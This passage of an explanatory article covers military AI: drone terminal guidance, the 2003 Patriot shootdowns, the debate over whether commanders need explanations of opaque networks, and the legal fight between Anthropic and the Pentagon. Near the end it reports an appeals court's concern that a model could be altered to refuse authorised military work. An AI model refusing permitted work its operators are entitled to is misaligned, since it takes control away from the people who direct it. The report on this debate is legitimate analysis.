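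Neither source provides a flight log that outsiders could check, and the official's 80% figure was a forecast. Pilots may also save guided drones for clear targets in the open, which would raise the rate regardless of how well the software works.

Still, the claim is plausible, because the task avoids most of the weaknesses that tests have found in recognition networks. A person chooses the target, so the software doesn't have to tell a tank from a bus, only find the same object again a fraction of a second later, in the same light and from nearly the same angle. A high hit rate therefore doesn't show whether the targets were right, since flying into a wooden decoy also counts as a hit. Some trackers don't use a neural network and instead look for the patch of pixels that best matches the last one.

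Both Ukrainian and foreign companies supply the equipment. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian firm, sells a guidance module that fits existing drones. Auterion, an American company with Swiss roots, announced in July 2025 that it would send 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. Helsing, whose Centaur program flew the Gripen, said in February 2025 that it would build 6,000 of its HX-2 attack drones for Ukraine, in addition to an earlier order for 4,000 of another type. These figures are for deliveries or orders, and the companies have an interest in publicising them.

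Ukraine's military intelligence reported in June 2025 that it had examined a Russian drone, the V2U, that can search for and select targets by itself. The drone contained a Chinese-made minicomputer with an Nvidia processor suited to running neural networks. This hardware makes the claim credible, but it doesn't show how well the drone can tell a lorry from an ambulance. If the drone does choose its own targets, it faces the recognition problem that terminal guidance avoids.

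### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Armed forces made comparable mistakes with automated weapons before neural networks entered military use. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the rule-based Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. Eleven days later, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, published in 2004, found several causes. The Patriot's computer classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were broad because programmers had based them on many such missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery was operating without its full communications equipment, so its crew couldn't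 easily check with others. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had stressed quick reactions and trust in the system.

A panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties and that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. At that scale, even a very rare error was likely to kill someone.

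The cases differ in where the fault lay, as far as anyone has established it. The Lavender entries are allegations that Israel denies.

| Case | Program | Data | Operators | Rules and organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Written criteria too broad | Friendly signal probably missing | Accepted the classification | Training stressed speed and trust; poor communications |
| Barisha, 2019 | Detected a real vehicle | No sign of who was inside | Judged the vehicle hostile | Second review never released |
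| Minab, 2026 | No misread picture reported | School still listed as military | Expected a check that Maven didn't make | Rushed planning; almost no civilian-harm staff |
| Lavender, alleged | About 10% of marked people wrong | Civil defence workers among the training examples | As little as 20 seconds per target | Army approved wide use at that error rate |

Investigators could identify the written rule that misclassified a Tornado as a missile in 2003, and programmers could narrow it. With a neural network, they might not find a rule to correct. Nobody had narrowed the rule before the war, though, so being able to read it did not save the Tornado's crew.

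## The dispute over whether commanders need explanations

A Patriot crew that knew how broad the software's missile criteria were might have doubted its classification of the Tornado as a missile, even without knowing how the software applied those criteria. Philosophers, lawyers and officials disagree about what a commander should know about a neural network: why it gave a particular answer, or when its answers are likely to be wrong.

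### What the rules require

Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, obliges armed forces to distinguish civilians from fighters and to attack only military targets. People who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian or if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. If they doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. States must also check whether a new weapon would break the law. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but it accepts the duties to distinguish civilians and take feasible precautions.

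None of these duties explicitly requires an explanation. Courts have judged commanders by what they could know at the time. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted the German general Lothar Rendulic of one charge, the destruction of northern Norway, because it had seemed necessary on the facts as he saw them. In 2003 a UN war crimes tribunal asked what a reasonable person would have expected from the information available to the attacker. The law doesn't settle the dispute, because that information could be an explanation of the network's label or a test report showing that such labels are nearly always right in similar conditions.

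The International Committee of the Red Cross comes closer to asking for explanations. In 2021 it recommended a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, if their effects cannot be "sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". The recommendation doesn't bind states, and it concerns a weapon's effects (what it will hit, where and when) rather than its internal calculations. But the two are hard to separate. If a network has learned to recognise wet grass instead of tanks, users who don't know this will wrongly predict what the weapon will hit on a dry field.

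The Pentagon adopted five principles for AI in 2020: it should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Traceability requires the Pentagon to give relevant personnel "an appropriate understanding" of the technology and how it was developed. Reliability requires it to test each system within defined uses, and governability requires it to be able to switch the system off. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, repeats these principles. It also requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) points out that the directive does not specify how personnel should acquire the understanding it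 calls for.

The 2023 version of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons may be out of date. In June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists its requirements for assurance, which do not include explanations: AI must be reliable, robust, steerable, controllable and protected from interference. The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of a Bloomberg report. The deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether a new directive has replaced the 2023 version.

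The Pentagon had already revised its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the new text describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Humans initiate those actions now. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, because the passage comes from a chapter on the future. The doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that officials and critics can't agree on what an "autonomous weapon" is.

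Meanwhile, the Pentagon plans to use more military AI. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a September plan to establish an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the command, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

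### The case for requiring explanations

Lindelauf and Meerveld take this position in a 2025 article, *Building trust in military AI starts with opening the black box*. The argument most relevant to commanders is that they need reasons they can check.

Suppose a network labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, and an informant also reports a launcher at that spot. If the network responded to the launch rails and the informant saw soldiers loading rockets, the two reports support each other. If both relied on the same long shape under a tarpaulin, the informant's report adds very little. A confidence score doesn't show which case applies, so the commander can't tell how much verification she has done.

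Explanations also matter after a mistake. If a network misidentified a bus as a launcher, the engineers may have trained it on poor pictures, an enemy may have deceived it, or an officer may have used it somewhere it wasn't designed to work. Different people would be responsible in each case. Investigators can sometimes find the cause from good records without interpreting a network, as when officials traced the Minab strike to an outdated database entry. But records of what users did won't reveal a fault in the network's weights.

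Engineers who don't know the cause of an error may also fix the wrong thing. They could add a thousand pictures of buses on dry tarmac, see the test score rise and send out new weights. If wet grass had caused the error, the network would make the same mistake in the next wet field.

### Dogs and their handlers

In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) accepts the points about investigation and correction, but argues that explanations are much more valuable to designers and troubleshooters than to the people who use a system in combat.

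He begins with weapons that contain little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile flies towards certain radio signals, and its user needs to know when it will work, not how its circuits work. Other systems are opaque, but in his view this does little harm. His example is programs that fly dogfights, where he thinks targeting mistakes are unlikely. That is plausible if someone else has already identified the opponent, but it would be a poor assumption if the program had to do so itself, since the Patriot shot down two friendly jets.

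Wood argues that when an opaque weapon operates without supervision, explanations are useless during the mission because nobody is there to read them. Before the mission, a full account of how the weapon would respond to every angle, temperature and kind of light would be too long to use, and a short one would leave out cases that matter.

If a person does supervise the system, explanations could help, but Wood sees several dangers:

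- A poor explanation can mislead. He cites an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" looked almost the same on one picture of a dog.
- A full explanation takes too long to read in combat and may require an engineer's training.
- Commanders may assume that anyone who can read the explanations can operate the system, and may cut back on training.
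- Officials may treat explainability as a box to tick before they approve a weapon.

Wood proposes that soldiers treat an opaque system the way a handler treats a combat dog. Nobody can read a dog's mind, but its handler has trained with it and can tell when it is likely to misbehave. Wood distinguishes six kinds of sniffing in his Labrador, Buddy, including one for food the dog suspects is nearby and another for food it has definitely smelled. An animal psychologist might know more about why dogs sniff and still predict Buddy's behavior less well than Wood does.

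The 2026 paper bases a procedure on the analogy. While engineers train the system, its future handlers take part, see which data go into it and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide whether to use it and are responsible for the result. Afterwards, they help find faults and have a say in retraining. Wood also softens his earlier position, granting that explanations could help a handler who already knows the system well. They could also create a false sense of security, and he says only experiments on real teams can settle which effect is stronger.

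Experiments so far have produced mixed results. In DARPA's programme, explanations helped people most when the system was wrong, which is evidence against Wood's view. But explanations that took a lot of mental effort to follow could make people perform worse, as he would expect.

Wood's main historical case, the Vincennes shootdown, is weaker because accounts of its cause conflict. He attributes it partly to the crew's overconfidence in Aegis, while Kahn and colleagues attribute it to the crew's rejection of what Aegis correctly showed. The shootdown still supports his narrower point that explaining the software's internal workings wouldn't have fixed the communication between crew and machine.

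### Familiar systems in unfamiliar places

The handler's experience is least useful when conditions change. A handler can usually see from a dog's behavior that it is nervous, but a network's confidence can stay high even when cloud or a new landscape has made it much less accurate. Shaya's radar network lost most of its accuracy in new scenes, yet a handler who had worked with it only in familiar ones would have had good reason to trust it.

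Wood anticipates part of this objection. He writes that novel environments will always be difficult for AI systems and that handlers should learn this by trying to make the systems fail. How much handlers learn depends on the conditions they test. If a network fails in one scene in a hundred, a handler who watches it in 200 randomly chosen scenes has an 87% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails only in snow and all the handler's training takes place in a desert, the chance is zero. The handler would still know to be careful in snow, but not whether the network's accuracy there was 90% or 20%.

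Handlers also need to find out when the system was wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about intuition, but in a 2009 paper they agreed that it deserves trust only if the environment is regular and people can learn from feedback. A dog handler soon discovers whether there was a bomb under the seat, but an analyst may never learn that a destroyed lorry was carrying food, not weapons, and rarely learns about a tank that the software and everyone else missed.

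The analogy also assumes a lasting relationship between one handler and one animal. Maven has more than 100,000 users, most of whom can't have taken part in its training. Each new version may fail in different situations from the old one. Wood himself notes that a fault in networked software can spread across many weapons, which doesn't happen with dogs.

None of this shows that a heat map would do better. Explanations are more useful when engineers obtain them before deployment, for example by hiding the vehicle and testing whether the network can still name it. The engineers can turn the result into an instruction for soldiers, such as "don't rely on this detector away from grassland". This fits Wood's division of labour, in which engineers study causes and handlers learn to predict behaviour. But handlers then depend on the explanations, even if they never see one in combat.

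Making the handler responsible raises a further difficulty. The 2024 paper assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems to avoid false alarms, even if this means missing more targets. If the allegations about Lavender are true, an army accepted that about one in ten people on its list was there by mistake. A careful handler can refuse to use such a system, but a junior officer who refused would be resisting a decision made far higher in the chain of command. The officer could also take the blame for a training set that someone else chose.

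### People are opaque too

Wood argues more broadly that humans are "fundamentally opaque" but we trust them anyway. A commander can't inspect the brain of a scout who reports a tank, and the scout may not know exactly how they recognized it. On this view, it would be inconsistent to demand more explanation from a network with a better record.

One argument for requiring explanations is that a commander can question a human scout. If the scout says he saw a gun barrel above the hedge, someone can check whether a barrel would be visible from where he stood. He may be wrong about what convinced him, since people often make up their reasons afterwards, but others can still test his claim. He also knows that he may have to repeat it to an investigator. A detector that outputs only "tank, 0.9" gives no reasons that others can test, so they can only check whether there is a tank.

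Another answer is that people understand human mistakes better than a network's. They know from a lifetime of experience that a tired or frightened scout sees more enemies than there are, but they have no such experience with a network that recognises mud instead of its target. Armies also check the judgment of people, who are opaque too, by requiring reports, second opinions and legal advice before many strikes. These procedures would be a sensible minimum for an opaque machine.

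Networks are easier to test than people in one respect, because engineers can show a frozen network the same scene a thousand times with one detail changed, whereas a scout would remember the scene. Overall, the argument that people are opaque too is a good reason not to demand an understanding of every weight before using a network, but it does little to address a commander's request for evidence she can check before an attack.

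### Judgement as a limited supply

A second paper from July 2026, *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026), argues that commanders should by default avoid opaque systems. Wood and Rebera describe judgement as a resource that decisions use up and rest restores. In their view, a commander should consider an opaque system when she expects to run out of judgement before making all her critical decisions, and when neither subordinates nor more predictable software can relieve her.

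One argument uses the example of a commander who can still follow events as an enemy masses aircraft and ground units, but who won't be able to if the enemy opens another front. She could then let an opaque system sort surveillance data or fire interceptors, but only at incoming missiles and drones. According to this argument, she shouldn't use the system if she lacks even a minimal understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make. If she understands it a little, she should restrict it to a small area and a short time. A superior should take the decision away from any commander who can't judge their own limits.

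This rule is much stricter than current practice, and stricter than the paper's own reasoning supports. Wood and Rebera first allow opaque systems that clearly improve outcomes, then recommend them only to prevent exhaustion. The difference matters because a second check like Maven's detection of the shepherd on the drone video could save lives even if the analyst were fully rested.

They also imagine a meter that runs from 100 to 0 and say that someone who ends the day well above 0 has delegated too much. The aim is to stop people from losing their skills. But a commander who plans to finish at exactly 0 leaves no reserve. If she underestimates the day's demands as often as she overestimates them, she will run out early on about half her days. The meter also doesn't exist, and a tired person is in a poor position to judge how tired she is.

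Wood and Rebera accept that technical features such as explainability can help a commander set limits, and they present judgement as one layer of protection among several.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Pentagon was about who decides whether an opaque system is reliable enough to be used for killing. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons under a contract worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

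TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that Anthropic argued today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions on their own. The Pentagon replied that private companies shouldn't dictate how the military conducts operations, which doesn't answer the claim about reliability. A company with no authority over a war can still be right about its product, and an elected government can use its authority to decide badly.

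In the experiments with simulated crises, language models changed their recommendations when only the wording changed, which gives Anthropic's caution some support. But none of those experiments had a model control a weapon, and a judgement about Claude doesn't settle whether a small network should steer a drone for its last 400 metres. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that objections to one kind of military AI often don't apply to another.

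On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, which required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it. Anthropic sued in California and Washington. In March Judge Rita Lin, hearing the California case, temporarily blocked the designation, writing that a Pentagon with real security concerns "could just stop using Claude". The military was still using Claude in the bombing campaign against Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

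On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that Anthropic's technology is "no riskier to the national security than any other 'black box'" model. She also found that the company had no secret access to models running in national security systems.

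The Pentagon won the Washington case, which concerned a different legal rule. On 25 September an appeals court ruled two to one that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its designation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that because Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would alter the model to refuse authorised work. The judges didn't doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives were irrelevant.

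Both courts considered how the opacity problem affects a customer. The Pentagon can't tell from Claude's weights what the model will refuse to do, just as an officer can't tell from a detector's weights what it will mistake for a tank. Lin considered this an ordinary feature of such models, while the appeals court accepted it as part of a reason to exclude one supplier. Testing could reveal many refusals in advance, though not all of them, and a replacement from another company would need the same tests.

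The September ruling let the Pentagon continue to remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their defence work, but it didn't exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. The company said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal. Neither court had to decide whether a language model is reliable enough to control a weapon.
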